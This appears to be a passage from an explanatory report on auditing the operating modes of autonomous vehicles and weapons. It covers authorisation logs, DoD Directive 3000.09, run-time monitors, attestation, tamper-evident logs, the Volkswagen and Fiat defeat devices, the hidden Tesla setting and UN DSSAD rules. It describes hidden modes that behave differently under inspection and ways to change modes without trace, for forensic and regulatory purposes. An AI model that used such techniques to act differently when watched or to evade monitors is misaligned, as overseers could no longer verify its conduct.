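The approval allows the port to use unsupervised operation, but somebody still has to permit it on a given night. The port can restrict this power to a role, such as duty manager, and give each manager a personal key for signing authorisations. The vehicle checks the signature before it changes mode. Each authorisation record would need roughly the following contents for later examination.

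| Content | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the entry | 1182 | A gap in the sequence reveals a missing entry |
| Vehicle | 07 | The port has several identical vehicles |
| Mode and area | Unsupervised, inside the fence | The permission may not cover the place of the accident |
| Person, role and key | Named duty manager, key 14 | Several managers share the role |
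| Start and expiry | 22:00 to 02:00 | The permission may have run out |
| Software and settings | Hash of each | The same mode name may cover different behaviour |
| Vehicle's response | Accepted at 22:00:04 | A command may never have arrived |
| End of the mode | Supervised from 01:52 | The mode may have ended early or continued after expiry |

An order in the manager's office is evidence that a mode was authorised, and the vehicle's acceptance is evidence that it was selected. The log should also contain refused requests and cancelled permissions. If a manager cancels permission at 23:30 while the vehicle is out of radio range, the manager's and the vehicle's records may both be accurate and still disagree about whether the mode was permitted at midnight.

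An expiry time is of little use unless the designers have decided what happens when it arrives. If the vehicle only displays a warning at 02:00, it can continue in a mode that nobody has authorised. If it stops, the expiry limits the effective mode as well as the authorised one.

If the duty managers share a key, its signature does not show which of them used it. A key left in a weapon's console creates the same doubt. Requiring a second person's signature makes misuse harder, but only if neither person holds the other's key. The managers should also be unable to edit the log. Approval records for software agents have similar problems, since one click may approve many later actions.

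### Switches and settings

The port could use a physical switch on each vehicle for unsupervised operation. A person would have to go to the vehicle to turn it, so nobody could change twelve vehicles at once from a distant office. An inspector could see the switch's position and seal the switch.

How a switch is wired matters more than how it looks. Some switches physically cut the connection between the self-driving computer and the steering, so the computer cannot steer, whatever its software contains. Others only send a signal to the computer, which may fail to act on it because of a fault or a modification, so these switches are effectively software settings.

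A software setting can carry a signature and an expiry time, and the system can record each change automatically. A simple switch keeps no record, so investigators who find it in the "supervised" position cannot tell whether somebody turned it after the accident. The best arrangement for later verification would combine a switch that breaks the circuit with a separate device that records when the circuit opens and closes.

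### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Approvals under the US directive on autonomous weapons define their authorised modes, so it matters which version is in force. The latest published version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and required a yearly review. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, treating the 2023 text as current and asking about safeguards if a revision shortened testing. The deadline fell on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text may still be in force.

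The directive requires a weapon's controls to give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The hardware and software need protection against tampering, in proportion to the consequences of interference or an unintended attack. The technology must also be auditable by "relevant personnel", who need not include outsiders. The directive does not explicitly require a weapon to record the mode in which it fired.

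Three senior officials must generally approve a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The exceptions include some supervised weapons for defending bases and vehicles, and semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Pentagon acquisition guidance must require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for an exception, so exempt weapons should have records too. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

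Because of the word "intended", the mode can't be reliably inferred from the approval. Just Security writes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". It discusses the Altius drone, which the US company Anduril makes and has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must in practice approve each attack. Just Security attributes this restriction to both the system's design and operating procedure. Where procedure alone imposes such a limit, a software audit won't find it, and a crew could exceed its authority without changing the software.

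The directive's rules on retesting are closer to configuration control. After initial operational testing, further software tests must identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, as directed by the Pentagon's testing office. A change to the "state transition matrix", the weapon's equivalent of the patrol vehicle's table, may require a new operational test of the whole system. A modified weapon needs new senior approval if changes to its algorithms, targets or other specified features take it substantially outside the previous approval.

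The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible for safety, but the approved baseline may change often as a result. An investigator needs the baseline for the day of the incident and proof that the weapon involved had received the update.

It is also unclear how closely programmes monitor their systems after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small compared with the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, if nobody monitors a deployed system,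 an unapproved change is less likely to be noticed before an accident.

Approvals may also become more temporary. A Pentagon memo on counter-drone systems, signed in September 2026, directs officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The authorised mode for a gun like the one on the invented air base could therefore depend on when an interim approval expires and whether someone judged a new setting to be a material change. Investigators would need a record of that judgement.

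Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In January 2023, a Pentagon official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon was still saying little that October. Secrecy about a weapon's modes may be militarily justified, but it means a foreign government has to trust what it is told about which mode was authorised.

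### What run-time monitors add

Run-time assurance supplements approval and testing before use with a monitor that runs during use. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes frameworks that monitor the autonomy software and keep it within validated limits. If necessary, they switch the system to a fallback mode or hand control to a human operator. The monitor can be simple enough to check thoroughly, even when the main software is too complex to test exhaustively.

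A separate monitor with its own fixed two-second limit would have stopped vehicle 07 at 02:31, despite the altered settings file. If the monitor had read its limit from that file, it would have waited 600 seconds, like the rest of the system. The first thing to establish about a monitor is therefore whether it is independent of the main system.

The monitor can also produce evidence by recording each intervention, the reason for it and the resulting mode. This record would show mode changes that no human selected. Like the glass box, the monitor would need to make regular entries, because an empty record could otherwise mean that it had stopped working. Even then, it would check only the conditions its designers had specified. For example, checking the radio link can establish that an operator was connected but can't show whether she was watching.

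Newer aircraft need more detailed records because the software in control can change during a flight. A Lieber Institute article describes an April 2026 flight test in which an aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy programs over three hours. A maintenance entry listing all three would be accurate but would not show which one was in control at a given minute. The article also notes that frequent over-the-air updates make it harder to keep auditable records current.

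### Legal responsibility under the UK Act

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a person's criminal liability depend partly on the authorised mode. The government authorises a vehicle together with particular self-driving features. For each feature, the authorisation specifies how it is engaged and disengaged, and where and in what circumstances it is meant to work. It also states whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control.

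While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is generally not guilty of offences arising from the way the vehicle drives. The company responsible for the authorisation answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators. A driver using ordinary driver assistance gets no immunity, however well the system steers, because nobody has authorised it as self-driving.

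The immunity can also end during a journey. The feature may issue a request for the user to take over, and once the time allowed has passed, the user is responsible for the driving even if she has not touched the controls. Suppose a feature allows ten seconds and issues its request at 14:02:00. The user is still immune if the car runs a red light at 14:02:08, but not if it does so at 14:02:12.

The authorisation would prove that the car had a self-driving feature and how long the user had to respond. Update records might prove that the approved software was installed. None of these documents could show that the feature was engaged at 14:02:00 or that the request reached the user. A court would need a record from the car itself, which is why regulators have begun to require dedicated recorders.

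## Examining the installed software, and mode changes that leave no trace

The auditor of vehicle 07 found the altered time limit by reading the settings file and computing its hash. This works only if the vehicle's computer returns the file it actually uses. Someone could modify the computer to return the approved file to auditors while using a different one. Engineers reduce this risk by checking or recording each piece of software before it runs. A small security chip, which the main computer can use but not alter, can keep the record.

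### Checking software at start-up

A computer starts in stages. A short program loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which starts the programs that do the machine's work. Under secure boot, each stage checks the maker's digital signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. No earlier program can check the first one, so the manufacturer puts it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

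Secure boot allows only software that the maker has signed, but that can include a version with a hidden mode and, without further precautions, an old version that the maker has since replaced. Designers may also leave the settings file outside the signature because each unit needs its own values. In that case, vehicle 07 would have started normally with its limit of 600 seconds.

Measured boot blocks nothing and keeps a record instead. Before a component starts, the previous one computes its hash and sends it to the security chip, often a type called a trusted platform module. The chip holds a register, a small memory cell that the main computer cannot set to a value of its choice. The computer can only ask the chip to update it:

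*new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)*

The symbol ‖ means that the chip joins the two codes end to end before hashing them. This is the same construction as a hash chain, with software components in place of attack records. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

In a simplified example, every hash has two digits, and *H* is the remainder when the joined four-digit number is divided by 97. Vehicle 07 loads a start-up program, its settings file and its driving program. The approved settings file hashes to 58 and the altered one to 83.

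| Component | Joined number, approved files | Register | Joined number, altered settings | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before start-up | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| Start-up program (hash 31) | 0031 | 31 | 0031 | 31 |
| Settings file (hash 58 or 83) | 3158 | 54 | 3183 | 79 |
| Driving program (hash 12) | 5412 | 77 | 7912 | 55 |

The driving program is identical in both cases, but the final value differs because the last step started from a different number. An auditor who expects 77 and gets 55 knows something has changed. To find out what, the auditor needs the list of component hashes the computer recorded during startup. Recalculating the register from that list gives 55 only if the list includes the 83, so the auditor would detect a false list that showed the approved 58 instead.

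With a hash this short, a forger could load a fourth file with the hash 09, which would bring the register from 55 back to 77. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a 256-bit hash. The method depends on the first program measuring the next component correctly, which is another reason to store that program in memory that nobody can rewrite.

### Remote attestation and the challenge number

An auditor in another city has to learn the register's value from a machine that may be dishonest. Remote attestation works in four steps:

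1. The auditor picks a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the machine.
2. The security chip signs the register's value and the challenge together, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The machine returns the signed answer and the list of component hashes.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the challenge, recalculates the register from the list, and compares each hash with the approved one.

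Without the challenge, the port could save a signed answer from the day of the approval and send it again after every later alteration. With the challenge, the auditor would reject the saved answer because it contains the wrong number. A correct answer proves that the chip signed it after the auditor chose the number.

The port could also cheat by passing the challenge to vehicle 08, which still has the approved files. To prevent this, the auditor has to know which chip is in which vehicle, for example from the delivery papers, and check that nobody has moved the chips.

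Attestation would let a state prove to its treaty partners, without sharing source code, that a weapon had loaded the declared version of its software. It would also partly address Altmann's worry that a state might upload a modified version after a visit, since a challenge a week later would return a different value. But attestation would only confirm a match with the declared version, and somebody would still have to establish which modes that version contains.

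### The mode setting an hour later

Suppose vehicle 07 starts at 22:00 with all its approved files, so the register contains 77. At 23:00 somebody switches it from supervised to unsupervised operation. The driving program already contains both modes, and the switch only changes a value in working memory. No component loads, so the register still contains 77. If the auditor sends a challenge at 23:05, the chip returns the new number, a valid signature and 77. It would also have returned 77 if the vehicle had stayed in supervised operation.

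Attestation therefore identifies the code that the machine loaded at start-up, which narrows the possible modes but does not establish which one was in effect. If an intruder alters the driving program in working memory after start-up, the register still contains the hash of the original, so attestation can also miss a change to the code itself.

The designers could make the driving program send a hash of the new mode to the register at every change. The value at 23:05 would then differ from 77, and an auditor could use the accompanying list to check the sequence of modes since start-up. However, a restart would clear the register, and the auditor could no longer verify the earlier sequence, so an investigator who arrives the next morning needs a log that survives a restart.

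### Logs with hardware protection

*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a log for robots and other machines, adapting an existing file system called SealFS. Before the robot starts work, a separate hardware security module generates a long random key, and the owner stores a copy elsewhere. For each log entry, the module takes the next unused piece of the key and computes a code from it, the entry, and the entry's position and length. The module then overwrites that piece of the key with random data and advances a counter, and the code goes into a separate file.

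If each entry uses 32 bytes of the key, the counter stands at 1,280 after 40 entries. An intruder with full control of the robot's computer can edit entry 17 but can't compute a matching code, because the piece of key for that entry no longer exists on the robot. An examiner with the stored copy can recompute the code and find the mismatch. If the intruder instead deletes the last three entries and their codes, the remaining 37 account for only 1,184 of the 1,280 bytes. This gap reveals the deletion, which a hash chain would miss, as long as the module never lets the counter decrease.

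As with Schneier and Kelsey's changing key, the protection covers only entries made before an intruder gained full control. A program can also change the mode without making an entry, which leaves the log intact but incomplete. The designers of the patrol vehicle could prevent this by having the steering accept unsupervised commands only with a code that the module issues after logging the change. The vehicle would then stop if the module failed, which is tolerable when patrolling a port, but the same design would probably not be tolerable for a gun defending an air base.

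It also matters who holds the copy of the key. The same keys create and check the codes, so anyone with the copy can forge the entire log. The owner can hold it if the concern is an intruder, but if the port is the suspect, somebody else has to. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the public key that checks them cannot produce them.

The proposal offers little measured evidence that the log would work well in practice. Abela and colleagues had not yet built the log when they wrote, and they measured a different safeguard, the isolation of the monitoring program from other software. In ten runs each of two scripted sessions with a chat program, isolation and monitoring together added about 0.04 percent to the running time. The scripts included pauses to imitate a human user, which could have hidden some delay. It was still unclear how well the module would cope with the extra work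 of protecting log entries.

The hardware can also fail. The same paper notes that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on the protected areas built into Intel, AMD and ARM processors. It attributes these attacks to protected and ordinary programs sharing parts of the processor, and allows for a separate module to avoid this. A state or company that owns the machine has an advantage over an ordinary intruder because it has ample time to take the hardware apart.

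### Volkswagen's hidden test mode

All these checks compare software with an approved version, so they can't detect a hidden mode in the approved version itself. To find one, somebody has to analyse the program. The best-documented example comes from diesel cars. To test emissions, regulators put a car on rollers and drive it through a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of circumventing these tests. Its cars had software that recognised a test and reduced some emission controls at other times, producing up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

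Contag, Li and colleagues published their analysis of this software, *How They Did It*, in 2017. The supplier Bosch built the engine computer and wrote its program, which the carmakers adjusted by setting constants. A single variable stored the mode as 1 for a test and 0 for the road. In its documentation, Bosch called this variable the "customer-specific acoustic condition".

The variable was set to 1 at engine start if the air pressure and three temperatures were within broad limits, which they nearly always were. The program then compared the distance the car had covered with the distance expected at that point in each of several standard tests. Later versions could hold seven of these profiles, each with an upper and a lower limit. Once the car's distance had fallen outside the limits of every profile, the variable changed to 0, and the computer used different values for fuel injection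 and for how much exhaust gas it fed back into the engine.

Attestation would not have exposed this mode. The car ran the same program with the same constants on the rollers and on the road, so the program's hash was the same in both places and only a value in working memory differed.

The team wrote a tool, CurveDiff, that searches firmware for this type of comparison. It analysed 926 firmware images, each a complete copy of an engine computer's software, and found a potential "defeat device", the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406. They covered eight years and more than a dozen models. In 333 of the 406, at least one test profile was active. The others contained the check, but with constants that no journey could satisfy.

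The constants could change within a month. The profiles were disabled in six Volkswagen Amarok images from April 2013 but matched European tests in four images from the following month. An examiner who looked only for the code would have treated all ten as equivalent. The team therefore also checked what the variable could affect. In at least 268 images it could affect exhaust recirculation, and the stored values confirmed that it did in 247 of these.

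Later versions were also better at detecting a test. Firmware dated December 2014 for the Passat added a check of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. California's regulator was by then investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

Contag and colleagues could not be certain that all their evidence was authentic, because some of the firmware and all the internal Bosch documentation came from enthusiasts who modify cars. They checked important parts of the documents against the code and obtained other firmware from Volkswagen's official portal for repair shops. A court would probably also want a firmware image read directly from the car in question.

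### The Fiat timer and the limits of the method

CurveDiff looks only for comparisons with a driving profile, so it could not have found the timer that the team identified in the Fiat 500X. The timer ran for 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after engine start, which is about as long as a standard emissions test. During that time, the car's computer could clean the nitrogen-oxide trap under rules labelled "homologation", meaning official approval. After that, only the rules labelled "real driving" applied, and the computer cleaned the trap less often.

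Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run emission controls only during one. The timer does not detect anything, so it may be compatible with the first half of that statement, but the researchers still considered it a defeat device in effect. They found it by reading Bosch's documentation and examining the firmware, and it would have been much harder to recognise without the labels.

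Felix Domke, a member of the team, continued this work on dozens of engine programs. *10 years of Dieselgate*, by Domke and Burger, reports that courts more often than not found the suspicious logic he identified to be a defeat device. So firmware analysis can meet a legal standard of proof, at least on whether a hidden mode exists.

Showing that a particular car was in that mode at a particular moment takes more evidence. In the Volkswagen case, an investigator could sometimes work out the mode because the conditions for changing it were fixed. With the firmware, the conditions at engine start and a record of the car's speed, the investigator could calculate when the car left the last test profile. This would not work if a person had chosen the mode, since a person's choice cannot be calculated from the car's speed.

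Weapons inspectors who watch a demonstration face a similar problem to the emissions testers. If a gun were always demonstrated at the same firing range, its software could detect the range's coordinates and keep the gun under direct command there. Even a crude test for inspectors would be enough, as long as it defaulted to the permitted mode when the result was uncertain.

### The Autopilot setting that suppressed prompts

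Tesla's Autopilot normally prompts drivers to apply a little force to the steering wheel, to check that they are supervising it. In a July 2023 letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2023) said it had learned of an Autopilot configuration that let drivers use the system for extended periods without these prompts. The agency was concerned that Tesla had introduced the feature into customers' cars, and that more drivers might try to activate it now that the public knew about it.

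An order attached to the letter required Tesla to answer, under oath and by 25 August, the questions an investigator would ask about any hidden mode. NHTSA asked which software version first contained the setting and how many cars had that version. It asked separately how many cars had the setting enabled, because a car could have the software without using the feature. It also asked how to activate the setting, how to return the car to its ordinary state, and whether activation changed anything else about the car's control.

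The letter does not show how many drivers used the setting. Tesla replied on time but confidentially, according to *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

The setting could mislead an investigator even if every entry in the car's log were correct. Autopilot would be on and the driver legally responsible whether or not the setting was enabled, so a record of the mode might look the same. Ten minutes without a prompt would normally suggest that the driver had kept applying force to the wheel, but not if the setting was enabled. The investigator would need a record of the setting as well as the mode.

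### What the Berlin researchers recovered

Three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin examined Autopilot's computer later that year. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the driver's seat*, the summary of their conference talk, reports that they extracted program code and user data. They argue that the security protecting Tesla's software from competitors also keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes.

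The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode*, citing the broadcaster rbb, reports that the students confirmed that a hidden "Elon Mode" exists, apparently the setting that NHTSA had asked about. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*, a hacker known as "Green" had reported the mode in June, and the students worked on a circuit board from a scrapped car. They also recovered a deleted video that had not been overwritten. The researchers' own summary mentions neither the hidden mode nor the video, so the evidence for both is second-hand.

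The extracted data also included a key, unique to that computer, that Autopilot uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. All the protected logs and attestation schemes above rely on nobody being able to extract their keys from the hardware. If a log's signing key leaked in the same way, the manufacturer could cancel the key after learning of the leak, but earlier entries would also be open to doubt.

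Before their work on Autopilot, the researchers had modified Tesla's entertainment system and temporarily switched on features that owners normally pay for. A manufacturer's list of a car's enabled features may therefore show what the company sold but omit features that someone else switched on.

### Six ways to change a mode without trace

A later inspection can fail to detect a mode change even if the software has the right version number and a valid signature. The table groups the ways this can happen by what hides the change.

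| What hides the change | Example | Record that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The setting is outside the version number | The time limit in vehicle 07 | A hash of the settings at every start-up and after every change, stored outside the machine |
| The maker has a remote switch | A manufacturer activates a dormant mode over the air | The maker's log of commands, or a signed receipt from the machine |
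| Somebody reverses an update before the inspection | A drone runs different firmware for two nights | A counter of installations in the security chip, with the hash of each version |
| The mode exists only in temporary memory | Volkswagen's test variable | A protected log entry for each change |
| The clock is wrong | The air-base console that ran nine seconds fast | A log of clock corrections, or time stamps from a second party |
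| Somebody deletes the log, or new data overwrite it | A car deletes its trip log after sending it to the maker | A copy in somebody else's hands, with numbered entries |

A hash of the settings would reveal differences that software numbers like those under Regulation 156 can miss, but it would also change whenever an operator adjusted something harmless, such as screen brightness. Designers can avoid these false alarms by keeping the settings that affect control in a separate file with its own hash.

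A remote mode change is hard to verify because the party that made it holds the record. If a company in one country changes the mode of a drone that another country operates, the operator may honestly deny knowing about it. The network provider's records could show that a message reached the drone at 02:10, but not what the message contained if it was encrypted. A receipt signed by the drone's security chip would contain the command, and the drone could send copies to the operator and the maker.

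Secure boot offers little protection against a reversed update. Suppose an air force installs different firmware in a drone on Monday, restores the declared version on Wednesday and receives inspectors on Thursday. If the maker signed both versions, the drone accepts both. The register records only Thursday's start-up, so every hash matches. But if the chip also counted installations, a count of 14 at the inspectors' last visit would now be 16, although the air force had reported no installations.

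Some devices use such a counter to refuse older software. This would make it harder to put the declared version back but also prevent crews from returning to a working version after a faulty update, so armed forces might not accept it.

If the mode is stored only in working memory, cutting the machine's power after an accident can erase the evidence. An examiner who arrives while the machine is still running may be able to copy the memory first. Otherwise, the examiner has to infer the mode from the firmware and sensor data, as in the Volkswagen case, which is possible only if the software follows fixed rules for changing modes.

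A wrong clock can make a correct log entry misleading. Suppose vehicle 07 switched to unsupervised operation at 02:35 and hit the dock worker at 02:40, but its clock ran ten minutes fast. The log would put the switch at 02:45, and the port's accurate security camera would put the collision at 02:40, so the vehicle would appear to have been under supervision when it hit the worker. If the vehicle's log also recorded the impact, the order of the two entries would show that the switch came first, despite the wrong clock. A counter in the log would make that order hard to reverse later.

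Deleted data can sometimes be recovered, because a computer often only marks the space as free and leaves the contents there until the space is reused. The Berlin video survived this way. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) reports that data from a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, did too. Those data had been marked for deletion in the car, although Tesla had received a copy.

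Deletion can also be routine. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard* (2022) cites "Green", who says that Tesla's trip logs record when or whether Autopilot was activated, and that the car deletes them after uploading them to the company. An investigator may then have to ask the manufacturer for the mode history, even if the manufacturer is the defendant. Once new data have overwritten the car's own copy, the investigator cannot independently check the manufacturer's copy.

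## Mode recorders required in automated vehicles

A DSSAD (data storage system for automated driving) logs every change of control between driver and system. Many cars already have a crash recorder, or event data recorder, which has its own rules in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes technical rules for much of the world. A crash recorder continually overwrites measurements such as speed and braking, and keeps the last few seconds only if an impact or similar event triggers it. If a car runs a red light without hitting anything, the crash recorder saves no data, but the DSSAD still shows when the driver last switched the automated system on or off.

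In 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the main purpose of a DSSAD was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. It accepted that the data could also help settle liability, but did not make this a primary goal, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making.

### What Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 has required a DSSAD in cars with automated lane keeping since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. These systems drive the car within its lane, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows 130 km/h and requires the recorder to make at least these entries:

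| Entry | Details that the recorder must distinguish |
|---|---|
| System activated | None |
| System deactivated | Driver used the off control, steered, accelerated while holding the wheel, or braked while holding the wheel |
| Takeover request | Planned event such as a motorway exit, unplanned event such as roadworks, driver unavailable, driver out of the seat or unbuckled, system failure, driver braked, driver accelerated, or driver used the indicator |
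| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the system brings the car to a stop | None |
| Severe failure | Failure of the automated system or of the vehicle |
| Collision | Collision detected, or crash recorder triggered |
| Lane change | Start, end or abandonment, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

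The recorder may discard most of the lane entries unless a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a similar event follows within 30 seconds.

The recorded reasons help an investigator tell an override from a deactivation. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, her braking takes precedence over the system's, but the system stays active and issues a takeover request. The entry "takeover request, driver braked" therefore means that the driver was slowing the car while the system was still steering it. A separate entry records suppressed driver input. The system may weaken or ignore input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision, so evidence that the driver turned the wheel does not prove that the car responded.

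If a working DSSAD has no activation recorded for a journey, a person drove the whole way, because the automated driving system must be off whenever the driver starts the engine. When the system switches off, no other function may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control. However, the driver can still turn on ordinary driver assistance, and the DSSAD does not have to record that.

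Each entry has a date, a time in whole seconds that must be accurate to within one second, and the reason for the event if the regulation lists one. The record must also identify the software present at the time of the event, by its software identification number under Regulation 156 or its version. An investigator therefore does not have to rely on a software number read weeks after the crash.

The regulation sets no minimum storage capacity, but the manufacturer must document the capacity. A full recorder overwrites its oldest entries first. According to a footnote, the working party was considering a requirement for 2,500 timestamps, to correspond to six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. A lorry with that capacity that generated 50 entries a day would overwrite each entry after 50 days, so the entries from a crash could be lost before an injured person had found a lawyer.

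In passenger cars and vans, the entries must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests. Investigators must be able to read them through the diagnostic port, even if the vehicle's main power supply has failed. The rule on tampering is much vaguer. It requires "adequate protection against manipulation", such as erasure, and leaves the method to the manufacturer, who must satisfy the testing body. It does not mention hash chains or signatures, so an outsider would have to ask what protection a particular model has.

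The automated system may activate only if the DSSAD is working. If the recorder fails during a journey, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over. A driver who says the car drove itself for half an hour with a broken recorder is therefore describing something an approved car should not do. A recorder fault in the last few seconds is more plausible, and the fault could prevent the recorder from storing the resulting takeover request.

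### A handover, second by second

In this invented example, a car with automated lane keeping approaches roadworks at 72 km/h and asks the driver to take over. Under Regulation 157, the system must keep driving in the meantime and intensify its warning within four seconds. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre. The driver responds in time, but the car's mirror hits a road worker.

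| True time | Event | Entry in the DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| 16:20:06.3 | The system detects the roadworks and asks the driver to take over | 16:20:06, takeover request, unplanned event |
| 16:20:10.3 | The steering wheel starts to vibrate | None |
| 16:20:12.9 | The driver puts a hand on the wheel | None |
| 16:20:13.4 | The system confirms that she is looking at the road and switches off | 16:20:13, deactivation |
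| 16:20:13.8 | The mirror hits the worker | None, because the car does not detect so light an impact |

A camera on a works vehicle, with an accurate clock, shows the mirror hitting the worker at 16:20:13.8. The investigator's only record of when the system switched off is the DSSAD's entry, 16:20:13. If the recorder drops fractions of a second, its clock read between 13.0 and 14.0 seconds past 16:20 at deactivation. The clock may also be wrong by up to the permitted one second either way, so the true time was between 12.0 and 15.0. The system may therefore have switched off anywhere from 1.8 seconds before the impact to 1.2 seconds after it. Even if the permitted error already includes the rounding, the range is 12.0 to 14.0, which still includes the impact. The recorder meets the regulation but cannot show whether the system or the driver was in control at the impact.

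A harder impact would have produced a collision entry, also at 16:20:13. Regulation 157 requires the record to show the order of entries that share a time stamp, so the investigator would see that the deactivation came first. However, the car may register an event late. If the bumper touched something at 16:20:13.39, the system switched off at 16:20:13.40 and the sensors detected the collision at 16:20:13.42, the record would wrongly indicate that the driver had control at first contact.

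The investigator can also read the mode entries for the 30 seconds before a crash together with the crash recorder's data. Where national law requires it, these entries omit the date and time and show only how long before or after the crash trigger they occurred. This avoids comparing two clocks, but the regulation does not specify how precise the interval must be. If the software calculates it from whole seconds, the interval in this example would be zero.

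The reason recorded for the deactivation may also be wrong. The regulation allows the system to switch off when an attentive driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, as happened here, but none of the four reasons that the recorder must distinguish describes this. A manufacturer might record it as steering, which would suggest that the driver had turned the wheel when she had only gripped it.

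Even a perfectly timed record would show that the driver had control for only 0.4 seconds, during which the car travelled eight metres. She could hardly have avoided the worker in that time. The interval of about seven seconds between the request and the deactivation is more useful evidence, and a possible timing error of a second or two matters less there. The DSSAD is good at showing that the system was driving for most of that interval and why it issued the request.

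### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully automated driving systems, which can do more than keep a lane on a motorway. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted on the same requirements twice because they belong to two treaties with different members. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Vehicles must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

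The new DSSAD keeps a mode history and also works somewhat like a crash recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it makes time-stamped entries when a feature switches on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the feature was designed for, and when the system falls back to a safer state. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, it also stores a continuous series of motion and sensor data.

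This series includes images. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafters agreed to make them mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a matching amendment for the global technical regulation. At the roadworks, the images would have started at 16:20:06.8, half a second after the takeover request, if the impact had triggered the recorder. The impact was so light that it might not have done so, in which case no images would have been recorded.

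The data may be stored in the vehicle or elsewhere, but they must be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. An investigator should therefore not need the manufacturer's software to read them. If the vehicle has controls for a human driver, its display must also show the data on activation and deactivation, although data-protection rules may restrict access to the time stamps. In that case, a driver at the roadside might be able to show a police officer that the system had been on but not when it was on.

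Storing the record outside the vehicle protects it from fire and from an owner who wants to erase it. It may also leave the manufacturer with the only copy, as with Tesla's trip logs. Depositing a hash of each new entry with an independent body would let a court check whether that copy had been altered.

Under a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object to Regulation 185. It takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. CTV News puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would stop it. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. Individual countries can still decline to apply the regulation. UN News reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

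The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 does not bind them. All three voted for the global technical regulation, which creates a weaker duty. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start its national procedure for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it finds it cannot. The global regulation does not require American manufacturers to fit a DSSAD until the United States writes the text into its own law.

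In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. One proposed chapter covers data capture and reporting, and the agency is accepting comments until July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

### National rules and voluntary standards

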